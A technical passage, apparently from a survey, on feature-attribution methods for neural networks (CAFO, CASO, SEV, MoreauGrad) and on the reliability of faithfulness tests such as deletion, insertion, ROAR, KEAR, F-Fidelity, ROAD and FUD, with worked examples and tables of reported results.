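CAFO loses the interdependence that the original definition was meant to capture, because no other feature appears in its formula for feature i. It shrinks every slope by λ₁, drops those that reach zero and rescales the rest. Except for ties at zero, it keeps the gradient's ranking. In the three-feature example at (1,1,1), λ₁ = 2 turns the slopes 4, 4, 1 into scores in the ratio 2 : 2 : 0. The function 4·x1 + 4·x2 + x3 has no interactions, but it has the same gradient there and therefore the same CAFO scores. At (0,0,0), only x3 has a slope in the original example, so CAFO can't pick out the pair x1 and x2 that the original definition finds.

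CASO keeps some of it, through the off-diagonal entries of H. Feature i now gets a nonzero score if

|gᵢ + Σ HᵢⱼΔⱼ| > λ₁, summing over all other features j

The loan applicant at (1,0,1) has slopes of 0, 4 and 1. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 3, CAFO gives scores of 0, 0.58 and 0.08, and CASO gives 0.55, 0.95 and 0.08. CASO gives x1 a higher score because raising x2 gives x1 a slope. But the effect depends heavily on λ₂. Under the rule that Singla and colleagues use, λ₂ would be 12 here, and x1 would score only about 2% as much as x2. At (0,0,0) CASO misses the pair entirely, because the required condition λ₂ > L/2 makes the penalty for changing both features larger than the gain. In a ReLU network, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian come only from the softmax and the loss, as derived in the previous section.

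Singla and colleagues report that their maps look less noisy than gradient maps clipped to a similar sparsity. For CAFO, the formula suggests that this is mostly a change of contrast. At equal sparsity, both methods keep the same input values, but CAFO also subtracts λ₁ from their slopes. With a threshold of 5, clipping leaves slopes of 10, 6 and 5.5 unchanged, while CAFO's soft thresholding reduces them to 5, 1 and 0.5, so the weaker ones nearly disappear from the picture. Other small differences can remain because the map adds together each pixel's three colour values. If the loss is linear, the clipped gradient is the exact solution of the original definition up to scale, since the best k features to change are the k with the steepest slopes.

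### The analyst chooses how many pixels are zero

The value of λ₁ determines how sparse the map is. Singla and colleagues start at 0.00001 and multiply by 10 until every score is zero. They then select the map with the highest loss among those in which at least 75% of the pixels, but not all, are zero. If no map qualifies, they halve the first λ₁ that produced an empty map and continue from there.

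They call the rule unsupervised, and it does adapt to each image, but it always leaves at least 75% of the pixels black, even for a network that uses every pixel. A map that is 80% black is therefore poor evidence that the network uses few pixels.

They also argue theoretically that, under a condition on the Hessian, replacing the count with the L1 norm doesn't change the solution. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify for a deep network, but say the sparsity of their maps is consistent with the theory. However, soft thresholding produces zeros whether or not the condition holds.

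The rest of their evidence was visual. They checked whether a map highlighted only the object of interest and, in images with two objects, whether it highlighted the predicted one. Both checks test plausibility. Numerical scores for CAFO and CASO came later.

### Sparse maps, sparse decisions and sparse functions

Part of the confusion is that "sparse" can describe the map, the decision or the function that the model computes.

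A map is sparse if a few features have most of the total score. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures this. Sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest, a₁ to aₙ, and let A be their sum. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (aₖ/A) · (n − k + ½)/n

The index is 0 when all scores are equal and 1 − 1/n when only one feature has a nonzero score. For the three-feature example at (1,1,1), it is 0.13 for Integrated Gradients, 0.22 for the gradient and 0.33 for CAFO with λ₁ = 2. The function and input are the same each time, so the differences come only from the attribution method.

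A decision is sparse if a few features can explain it. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), which counts features instead of scoring them. SEV compares a person with a reference, such as a typical member of the population. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the person's features that we must reset to their reference values to flip the decision. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the person's values that we must copy into the reference to produce the person's decision.

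In their loan example, the applicant rents, wants more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. The model rates the applicant as high risk. Giving the reference the larger loan makes it high risk too, so SEV⁺ is 1. But SEV⁻ is 2, because renting and a high-school education together still give the applicant a high-risk rating even with the smaller loan.

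On a German credit dataset, Sun and colleagues trained three types of model that used up to all 20 features. The models' average SEV⁺ ranged from 1.00 to 1.10, and their average SEV⁻ from 1.58 to 1.74. On an income dataset, a logistic regression with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. When they trained a logistic regression specifically for a low SEV⁺, the average fell to 1.00, although none of its coefficients were zero. So a low SEV doesn't mean the model ignores the other features, which can still change the predicted probability without flipping the decision.

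Attribution scores do not reliably find these small sets. For a model that predicts reoffending from seven features, Sun and colleagues reset features in order of either their SHAP scores or their scores from LIME, which fits a simple model near the input. On average, they had to reset about half the features to flip the prediction, more than SEV⁻ required.

They also criticise DiCE, a method that searches for altered inputs with a different prediction. For one person, DiCE flipped the prediction to "won't reoffend" by raising the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5, which they call nonsensical. This change is implausible, but if the model really makes that prediction, the explanation is faithful and the model is at fault. SEV could easily miss this fault, because it only tries values from the person and the reference.

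Finally, a function is sparse in its interactions if we can write it with few terms. The function 4·x1·x2 + x3 needs only two of the eight possible terms, which include the constant. Methods for finding interactions in long texts depend on this kind of sparsity.

The table compares these properties for three functions of 20 features. The input is all ones, the reference is all zeros, and the decision is positive when the output exceeds half its value at the all-ones input.

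| Function | Gini index of the gradient | SEV⁻ | SEV⁺ | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2·…·x20 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 + … + x20 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 10·x1 + 0.1·(x2 + … + x20) | 0.79 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

All three functions use every feature. The product has the least sparse gradient map possible, although the product has only one term and resetting any single feature flips the decision.

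### A sparse map of a model that uses everything

Suppose a model adds up 100 features, ten with a slope of 2 and ninety with a slope of 1. At an input of all ones, the output is 110. If we again use the output in place of the loss, the tuning rule tries λ₁ = 0.1, which leaves every feature with a nonzero score, then λ₁ = 1, which sets the scores of the ninety weaker features to zero, then λ₁ = 10, which sets every score to zero. It therefore selects the map with ten features, even though the ninety features that score zero contribute 90 of the 110 units of output.

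We can check this directly by resetting all the zero-scoring features to the baseline together. If the model used only the highlighted features, the output would hardly change. Here it drops from 110 to 20, whereas resetting the ten highlighted features reduces it only to 90.

This check is harder to interpret for photographs, since blacking out three quarters of an image makes it unlike anything in the training data. A gentler check moves each zero-scoring feature by 0.01 against its slope. This lowers the output by 0.9, while moving the highlighted features the same way lowers it by 0.2. For changes this small, we can get the same information from the gradient alone, by adding up the absolute slopes that the threshold set to zero and dividing by the sum for all features. Here that share is 82%, and anyone who publishes a thresholded map could report this share with it.

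Sparsifying a map can also lower its score on removal tests. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) shows one image for which sparsifying the gradient map lowered its score by more than 82%. We can't infer the typical loss from a single example.

### Training a model to have sparse gradients

Gong and colleagues propose changing the model instead of the map. They use adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to raise its loss. In the common version, each input value can move by at most ε. For small ε, the worst alteration moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so

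worst-case loss ≈ loss + ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

Training on these inputs therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the gradient. The weights adjust during training, so the network itself ends up with many slopes near zero. CAFO instead applies its L1 penalty after training, when the model can no longer change.

Gong and colleagues tested this on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. They measured sparsity with the Gini index and the usefulness of the maps with DiffROAR, which removes either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels and compares how much predictive information is left in the images. A higher DiffROAR is better. The group version in the last row penalises patches of pixels together.

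| Training | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.5 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
| L1 penalty, ε = 0.01 | 56.7 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| L1 penalty, ε = 0.05 | 62.0 | 2.12 | 84.1 |
| L1 penalty, ε = 0.10 | 65.5 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Group penalty, ε = 1.00 | 52.7 | 0.40 | 83.8 |

A light penalty improved the Gini index, DiffROAR and accuracy. Heavier penalties made the maps even sparser but lowered DiffROAR and accuracy. The group penalty gave sparser maps than standard training but a much lower DiffROAR, so a higher Gini index doesn't by itself mean that a map is better at identifying informative pixels.

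*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks and a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects from the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss, favouring those with small weights and a small average L1 norm of the gradient. The proof doesn't cover deep networks or the original form of adversarial training.

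Their experiments on deeper networks fit the theory. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger values of ε in training went with sparser gradients. The share of slopes below a fixed size would rise even if the whole gradient shrank, but Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on overall scale, showed the same trend. Neither stronger weight decay nor adversarial training with a limit on the straight-line length of the change increased Hoyer sparsity. That supports the explanation, because a limit on straight-line length penalises the gradient's own straight-line length, which doesn't specifically push slopes to zero.

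A sparse gradient map of one of these networks accurately shows its slopes for one image, but the network may respond to different pixels in the next. As with networks trained for low curvature, the map doesn't explain the network the developers had before.

### Smoothing the map and leaving the model alone

MoreauGrad, which Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, introduced, makes maps smoother and optionally sparser without retraining. It replaces the class score f with a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope:

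envelope(x) = minimum over x̃ of [ f(x̃) + ‖x̃ − x‖²/(2ρ) ]

ρ controls how far x̃ can be from x. The map is the gradient of the envelope, which equals the gradient of the original function at the minimizing x̃. MoreauGrad therefore gives the gradient at a nearby input where the class score is lower. Zhang and Farnia prove that, for suitable ρ, a small change to the image can change the map only by a limited amount.

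The sparse version adds a penalty of η times the L1 norm of x̃ − x and uses the resulting change, divided by ρ, as the map. Increasing η turns more pixels black. Zhang and Farnia tuned η by experiment, so the sparsity again depends on the analyst. They tested visual quality and resistance to manipulation, but not faithfulness. If f is linear, their formula is the same as CAFO's apart from sign and scale. With η = 1, it would highlight the same ten features in the 100-feature model and give the other ninety a score of zero.

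## How do removal tests measure faithfulness?

To test whether an attribution is faithful, most researchers remove features in order of their scores and record how the output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined two versions of this test that remain in wide use.

The deletion test starts with the whole input and sets features to their baseline values one at a time, from highest-scoring to lowest, running the model after each removal. The tester plots the output against the share of features removed. If the highest-scoring features matter, the output falls early, so a small area under the curve is good.

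The insertion test starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order. The output should rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better. For images, the output is usually the probability of the predicted class, which keeps both areas between 0 and 1.

### Both tests on the three-feature example

Deleting x1, x2 and x3 in that order takes the output from 5 to 1, leaves it at 1, then takes it to 0. The area under the curve is its average height. The three steps have average heights of 3, 1 and 0.5, so the area is 4.5/3 = 1.5.

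| Order | Outputs during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 5, 1, 1, 0 | 1.50 | 0, 0, 4, 5 | 2.17 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2.17 | 0, 1, 1, 5 | 1.50 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 1.17 | 0, 0, 1, 5 | 1.17 |

Both tests score the order x1, x2, x3 better than x3, x1, x2, which seems right. The order x1, x3, x2 gets the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Once x1 is removed, x2 has no effect, so removing x3 next lowers the output sooner. But x1 and x2 have identical roles in the function, so there is no good reason to rank x3 between them.

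Someone who only wants a good deletion score can search directly for a feature order that produces one. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wang and Wang that did this. The resulting orders changed the prediction as much as possible but no longer explained the model.

### What the curves leave out

Like the removal tests discussed earlier, the curves depend only on the ranking. RISE, the attribution method from the same paper, scores a pixel by the model's average output over random masks that keep it. If each feature has a 50% chance of being present, RISE gives the features in the three-feature example scores of 2.5, 2.5 and 2. These scores sum to 7, and x3's score is twice its contribution. They still produce the same curves as the Shapley values of 2, 2 and 1, because both rank the features the same way.

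Each curve also uses only n + 1 of the 2^n masks. For 20 features, that is 21 out of more than a million, or 40 if both tests are run. The deletion curve for x1, x2, x3 would be the same for the function 4·x1 + x3, which ignores x2. Insertion does distinguish the two functions, because adding x1 alone raises the output of 4·x1 + x3 to 4 but leaves the output of the original function at 0. Adding up the insertion error over all subsets avoids depending on a single path, but this is practical only for small n.

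A group explanation has to be turned into a ranking before either test can score it. Suppose a method correctly reports that x1 and x2 contribute 4 together and x3 contributes 1. The tester has to rank x1 and x2 first, in either order, which gives a deletion area of 1.5. A method that ranks x3 between them gets 1.17. Lower is better on the deletion test, so the more accurate description gets the worse score.

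The curves also may not reflect how much of the input an explanation highlights. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, compared two maps of the same image. One marked about 25% of the pixels as important and the other about 89%, but both had a deletion score of 0.118. They propose a score that subtracts the highlighted share, which gives the maps 0.617 and −0.019 respectively. This favours compact maps, even when the model uses most of the image and a faithful map would have to be large.

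According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out a few regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Tests on text often remove or keep a fixed number of words, k, instead of following a whole curve. The two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = f(all features) − f(all except the top k)

sufficiency = f(all features) − f(only the top k)

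High comprehensiveness is good because removing the important words should change the output a lot. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the important words alone nearly reproduce the output.

In the three-feature example with k = 2, the pair x1 and x2 has a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency of 1, while the pair x1 and x3 has a comprehensiveness of 5 and a sufficiency of 4. The pair x1 and x3 therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, and x1 and x2 scores better on sufficiency. The two measures disagree because removing one member of an interacting pair destroys the joint effect, so preserving it requires keeping both.

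Redundant evidence causes a different problem. Singh and colleagues show a case where the model predicts correctly from the highlighted region alone and also from everything outside it. The map scores well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness and deletion, because removing the highlighted region has little effect on the prediction. It gets these poor scores even though it correctly shows one of the sets of evidence that support the prediction.

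*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the removal test that counts correct predictions over a dataset. Fid+ is the drop in accuracy after removing the top features, and Fid− is the drop after keeping only those features. Neither score reflects changes in confidence that leave the predicted class the same.

### Infidelity uses the size of the scores

Infidelity is the same average squared error as the local infidelity defined earlier, but the changes to the input don't have to be small. For example, the tester can add random noise or blank out patches. The formula is written for scores that are slopes, but it also works for contributions in the three-feature example, because every feature there is a distance of 1 from its baseline value.

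The sets of scores below all rank x1 and x2 equal and above x3, so they have the same deletion and insertion curves, but their infidelity differs greatly.

| Scores | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, over all eight masks |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 1 (gradient, leave-one-out) | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 1 (Integrated Gradients, Shapley value) | 2.67 | 2 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2 (RISE) | 1.83 | 1.38 |
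| 20, 20, 10 | 198 | 646 |

Which method scores best depends on which removals the tester chooses. Leave-one-out does best for single removals, but RISE has the lowest infidelity over all masks, despite giving x3 twice its true contribution. Removing x1 and x3 together lowers the output by 5. The Shapley values predict a drop of 3. The RISE scores predict 4.5, which is closer because the excess for x3 makes up for some of the missing interaction. A low infidelity therefore doesn't mean that each score is right. Tests on long texts often use a related measure, R² over random masks, which measures how much of the variation in the output the explanation predicts.

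### Did the output drop because of the missing feature?

All these tests assume that the output changes because the model has lost the removed features. But removal can also produce inputs unlike those the model learned from, such as the blacked-out photographs mentioned earlier, and the model may respond to them unpredictably. Because of this problem, called distribution shift, a drop in the output could come from the missing features, the unusual input, or both. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) makes the same point about text, where deleting words leaves unusual sentences.

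The fill can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region inserted on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier, so they start insertion from a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they kept a constant fill, because the aim there is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible" and blurring small regions didn't do that. This is an odd aim for a test of faithfulness, because the output also falls when the fill confuses the model. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) mentions one of their images, whose predicted class changed after the test hid only about 4% of the pixels. The classifier may have lost its main evidence or reacted to the grey specks.

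Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, measured how unusual the altered images are. They gave an automatic detector pairs of real and altered images and computed its AUROC, the chance that it rates the altered image as more unusual than the real one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For images from deletion and insertion tests, the AUROC was 0.90 with ResNet-50 and 0.88 with ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image in patches.

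*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because deletion begins with images close to the original. *ICE* (2026) compares the effect of altering the chosen words with the effect of altering random words in the same way, which largely cancels out the effect of the alteration itself. Other remedies adapt the model to altered inputs or make the altered inputs more realistic.

### Retraining after removal

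Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. The tester computes attributions for every image in the training, validation and test sets and removes the same share of top-scoring pixels from each. The tester then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images, so that it is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels contained information needed for the task, which counts in favour of the attribution.

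Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random. This would count strongly against those methods if ROAR measured faithfulness, but *EvalAttAI* (2023) objects that retraining changes the model's parameters, so the test no longer evaluates the explanation on the model it came from. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the original model uses only one. A faithful attribution gives the other a score of zero. When the tester removes the used column and retrains, the new model learns from the copy and its accuracy stays high, so the faithful attribution fails the test.

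The new model can also learn from the shape of the removed pixels. If an attribution highlights exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 7. Zheng and colleagues credit Rong and colleagues with identifying this information leak in 2022.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Testing three methods at nine removal levels with five repeats would take 135 full training runs. Because ROAR produces one accuracy for a whole dataset, it can't show whether the explanation of a particular image is faithful, as Singh and colleagues point out.

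### Why negative scores distort retraining

Cai and colleagues trace part of ROAR's bad results to negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with strongly negative scores remain, and they can be very informative.

Suppose a pen stroke appears in 60 pictures of a 9 and 40 pictures of a 4. It is better evidence for a 9 than for a 4, so it gets a positive score in the 9s and a negative score in the 4s. ROAR removes it only from the 9s. Before the removal, a picture with the stroke had a 60% chance of being a 9. Afterwards, only 4s contain the stroke, so the retrained model can use it to identify those 4s with certainty.

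A feature can also get a negative score even when it supports the correct class. If it raises the logit for "cat" by 1 and every other logit by 2, the probability of "cat" falls. Its attribution is then positive for the logit but negative for the probability.

Their remedy, KEAR (keep and retrain), removes the lowest-scoring pixels instead of the highest-scoring ones and then retrains, so high accuracy is now a good result. They compared the two tests on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and STL-10 (photographs), with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad, listed in the table, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

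| Dataset | Pixels left | Random choice | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest-scoring 10% (ROAR) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | Highest-scoring 10% (KEAR) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest-scoring 10% (ROAR) | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest-scoring 10% (KEAR) | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
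| STL-10 | Lowest-scoring 10% (ROAR) | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| STL-10 | Highest-scoring 10% (KEAR) | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

Under ROAR, all three methods look worse than random, which reproduces the original finding. Under KEAR, all three beat random and Integrated Gradients does best, although its lead on CIFAR-10 is well within the variation between runs. The table also shows that on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, models were slightly more accurate with the pixels that the gradient and SmoothGrad ranked lowest than with the pixels they ranked highest.

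Cai and colleagues replace retraining with fine-tuning to reduce computation. The fastest version, KAFT-C, updates only the model's final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, it is 100 times faster than KEAR. It also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the tested model stays closer to the one the attribution explains. On MNIST, KAFT-C gave 96.5% for Integrated Gradients and 32.9% for random pixels.

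They support the new tests partly by arguing that the rankings match theory, which they think predicts that Integrated Gradients should do best. This is weak support, because a test should check whether such expectations are right. Keeping the top pixels also doesn't stop the mask from leaking information about the class. An attribution method could highlight the top left corner for one class and the bottom right for another, and a retrained model could identify the class from the position of the kept pixels alone.

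The theory failed in one of their larger experiments, which ran KAFT-C on Swin-T, an image transformer, using ImageNet. With 40% of pixels removed, accuracy was 51.6% for random removal, 57.4% for Integrated Gradients and 69.3% for a version of Integrated Gradients that adds noise along the path. When they instead removed the pixels with the largest absolute scores, Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than random because accuracy was higher, at 54.9% against 51.6%.

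One explanation they suggest is that interactions cancel along the path. For (x1 − x2)² at (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero, although removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise, which they think reveals such interactions, wouldn't help with this function because it raises and lowers the slopes equally, leaving their average at zero. Their other explanation is that the gradient is almost flat along much of the path. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

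### Fine-tuning on random removals

F-Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts missing. The masks don't depend on any attribution, so the model can't learn to infer a class from the shape of an explanation. The same fine-tuned model can also be used to test every attribution method.

During the test, F-Fidelity removes a random selection of the top features, never more than the limit used in fine-tuning. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches, the limit is 10% of them, and the explanation marks 400 as important. Removing half of the important patches would mean removing 200, so the limit reduces this to 100. The method averages the drop in accuracy over many random selections, then does the same with the unimportant patches.

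Zheng and colleagues validated F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method, so they knew in advance how the resulting explanations should rank. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests. Plain Fid+ and Fid− sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. Recovering a known ranking is stronger evidence than agreement with theory, because the only assumption is that noise makes an explanation worse. It doesn't show that F-Fidelity can rank two different methods that are both reasonable.

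The limit controls how much of an image is missing, but not which parts. The fine-tuning masks remove parts at random, while an explanation's top features often lie together on one object, so the test images can still be unlike those used in fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues also object that fine-tuning changes the model being explained.

Developers can avoid that objection by using the fine-tuned model in practice, so that the test and the explanation concern the same model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on text with random words masked, so that masked text is normal input for it. The fine-tuning didn't reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. However, this approach only works for developers who can choose how to train their model.

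### Filling the gap with something realistic

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and choose a better fill. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves a system of linear equations for all the missing pixels. ROAD needs no training, and it blurs the outline of the hole so that the mask's shape reveals less. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the detector's AUROC for ROAD images was 0.71 with ResNet-50 and 0.76 with ViT-B/16, lower than for ordinary deletion and insertion but well above chance.

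Averaging neighbouring pixels can't restore texture or objects in a large hole. FUD, which Zhu and colleagues introduce, instead uses a diffusion model, a model that generates images by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. FUD keeps the top-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, and after each step FUD resets the kept pixels to their original values.

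When the diffusion model fills the gaps in a picture of a cat, it might paint in a new cat. To prevent this, FUD uses the classifier's gradient to push the fill away from the predicted class. The paper's text says this happens in the last 5% of steps, but its printed algorithm does it in the early steps. The tester repeats the process with fewer and fewer of the original pixels. An attribution scores well if the classifier stays confident even after many pixels have been removed.

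On 1,000 ImageNet images, FUD lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.69 for ResNet-50 and 0.65 for ViT-B/16. It also made confidence fall more steadily. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if confidence falls at every step and near 0 if there is no trend. With FUD, τ was higher than with ordinary deletion for all eleven attribution methods on both models. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, it rose from 0.22 to 0.69. The ranking of the methods also changed, and the one with the best insertion score came tenth under FUD.

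Smoother curves are not necessarily more faithful. For the function 2·x1 − x2, deleting x1 and then x2 takes the output from 1 to −1 and back up to 0. The rise is correct because x2 lowers the output. The push away from the predicted class also lowers the classifier's confidence directly, so some of the fall in confidence may come from the push rather than the missing pixels. Zhu and colleagues don't report a test with a known correct ranking, like the one for F-Fidelity. FUD takes about 4 seconds per image with 100 diffusion steps, or 0.4 seconds with 10, while painting pixels black is almost instant.

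Realistic fills also change what the test measures. Suppose x1 and x2 in the three-feature example are neighbouring pixels that nearly always have the same value. After the tester removes x1, a realistic fill copies the value 1 from x2, and the output stays at 5. The test then scores x1 as unimportant, although the model multiplies by it, because the test now measures whether x1 adds information that the other pixels lack. Cai and colleagues raise the related objection that most attributions compare the input with a particular baseline, so a test with a different fill can evaluate them against a baseline they didn't use.

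Researchers can make a similar substitution when testing language models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second model to rewrite the highlighted words so that the text stays fluent and the prediction changes. The rewritten text is more natural than text with gaps, but the result depends on both the words the second model adds and the words it removes.

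## Can the faithfulness tests themselves be trusted?

We can check a faithfulness test by comparing its results with those of other tests, seeing whether its results stay the same when we change something irrelevant, and trying it on cases where we already know the answer.

### Comparing tests on tables of data

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared three tests on five datasets, including loan applications and spam emails. For each dataset, they explained a linear model and a small neural network. They used Integrated Gradients and two versions of SHAP, each with four kinds of baseline, and added random scores as a control. They then used each test to rank the explanations from most to least faithful.

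The prediction gap test adds random noise to the top k features and measures how much the output changes. The ablation test works like the deletion test, but measures the model's performance over the whole dataset. The third test, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of each method's explanations with those of the other methods, and rates the method closest to the rest as best. It doesn't alter any inputs.

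Barr and colleagues concluded that there was little consensus, but their rankings suggest that the disagreement came mainly from one metric, bottleneck distance. The other two, prediction gap and ablation, picked the same top three explanations, in the same order, on all five datasets. Bottleneck distance measures how typical an explanation is, not how faithful. As Barr and colleagues acknowledge, it will probably pick a bad explanation if most of the candidates are bad.

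Agreement doesn't show that the other two tests are right. Barr and colleagues also made explanations with a known amount of damage. They started with the exact contributions in a logistic regression (each feature's value times its coefficient), then shuffled these explanations between rows, increasing the share of rows affected. A valid test should give steadily worse scores as that share grows, and only ablation did. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half the rows were shuffled, and the prediction gap did not fall steadily.

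The prediction gap also depends on k. On the spam data, one Integrated Gradients baseline ranked first for k up to 11, another for k from 12 to 41, and a third for larger k. At one setting, random scores ranked above Integrated Gradients with one of its baselines.

### Comparing tests on images

Disagreement is easier to see on images. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared six attribution methods on nine image classifiers and five language models. The table gives some of its results for ResNet-50. Grad-CAM, one of the methods, draws a coarse map from the activity in a late layer of the network, weighted by the gradient of the class score.

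| Map | Average drop in probability, highest-scoring pixels removed first | Extra drop compared with the reverse order | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.32 |

A different method ranks first in each column. The first column is a poor guide on its own. Removing pixels in random order lowers the probability almost as much as removing them in Grad-CAM's order, so most of the drop comes from removing pixels, whatever the order. The second column subtracts this common effect, which moves Grad-CAM from last of the three methods to first.

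Across combinations of model and method, the correlation between the first two measures was only 0.29. The second measure agreed better, at 0.58, with a consensus score, which measures how closely one model's map resembles the average map over several models. That score is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, would produce the same map for every model and score perfectly.

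In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) also found low correlations between most of the tests they ran on eight image datasets. Versions of one test that differed only in the fill usually correlated more strongly. On ImageNet, deletion scores with a constant fill had a correlation of 0.87 with blurred-fill scores and 0.85 with random-fill scores. For insertion, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.54.

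### Do method rankings carry over?

A developer will want to know whether a method that won a benchmark would also win on their own model. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight methods using six convolutional networks and four image datasets. They removed pixels from highest-scoring to lowest and, separately, in the reverse order. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8.

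| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

If the eight methods were ranked at random, a correlation that high would turn up about once in a hundred comparisons. The rankings agree more often than by chance, but not often enough to rely on. They were much more stable within a single training run, where the rankings after 100 and 150 passes through the data nearly matched the one after 200, so random measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. ROAD, which fills missing pixels from their neighbours, didn't solve the problem. When Duan and colleagues tried it on four combinations of network, dataset and removal order, no two rankings were strongly correlated.

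A leaderboard combining all 26 rankings puts the gradient multiplied by the input first and Integrated Gradients second. A leaderboard like this gives a developer a sensible first guess, but the top method may still do badly on their model.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to transformers and to ten medical datasets. It averages the ranks of 11 methods over six measures. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet and 7.78 on CT images. SmoothGrad came first overall on ResNet-50 and second from last on ViT-Base, a vision transformer. The best method differed even between two models with the same architecture. Grad-CAM came first on ViT-Base, but occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, came first on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Only three of the six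 measures concern faithfulness, so a worse average rank doesn't always mean a less faithful method.

Some of this variation may be real, because a method can be more faithful to one network than to another, and a good test should then rank it differently. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, a fast gradient-based method, with DeepSHAP, a slower method built on it. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of images according to most tests. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images according to almost every test. The ranking therefore depended more on the dataset than on the choice of test.

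### Changing how words are removed

Changing the fill is a stricter check because the model, the input and the attribution all stay the same, so any change in the verdict must come from the test.

*ICE* reports this check for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tester keeps the top-scoring fifth of the tokens and computes how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

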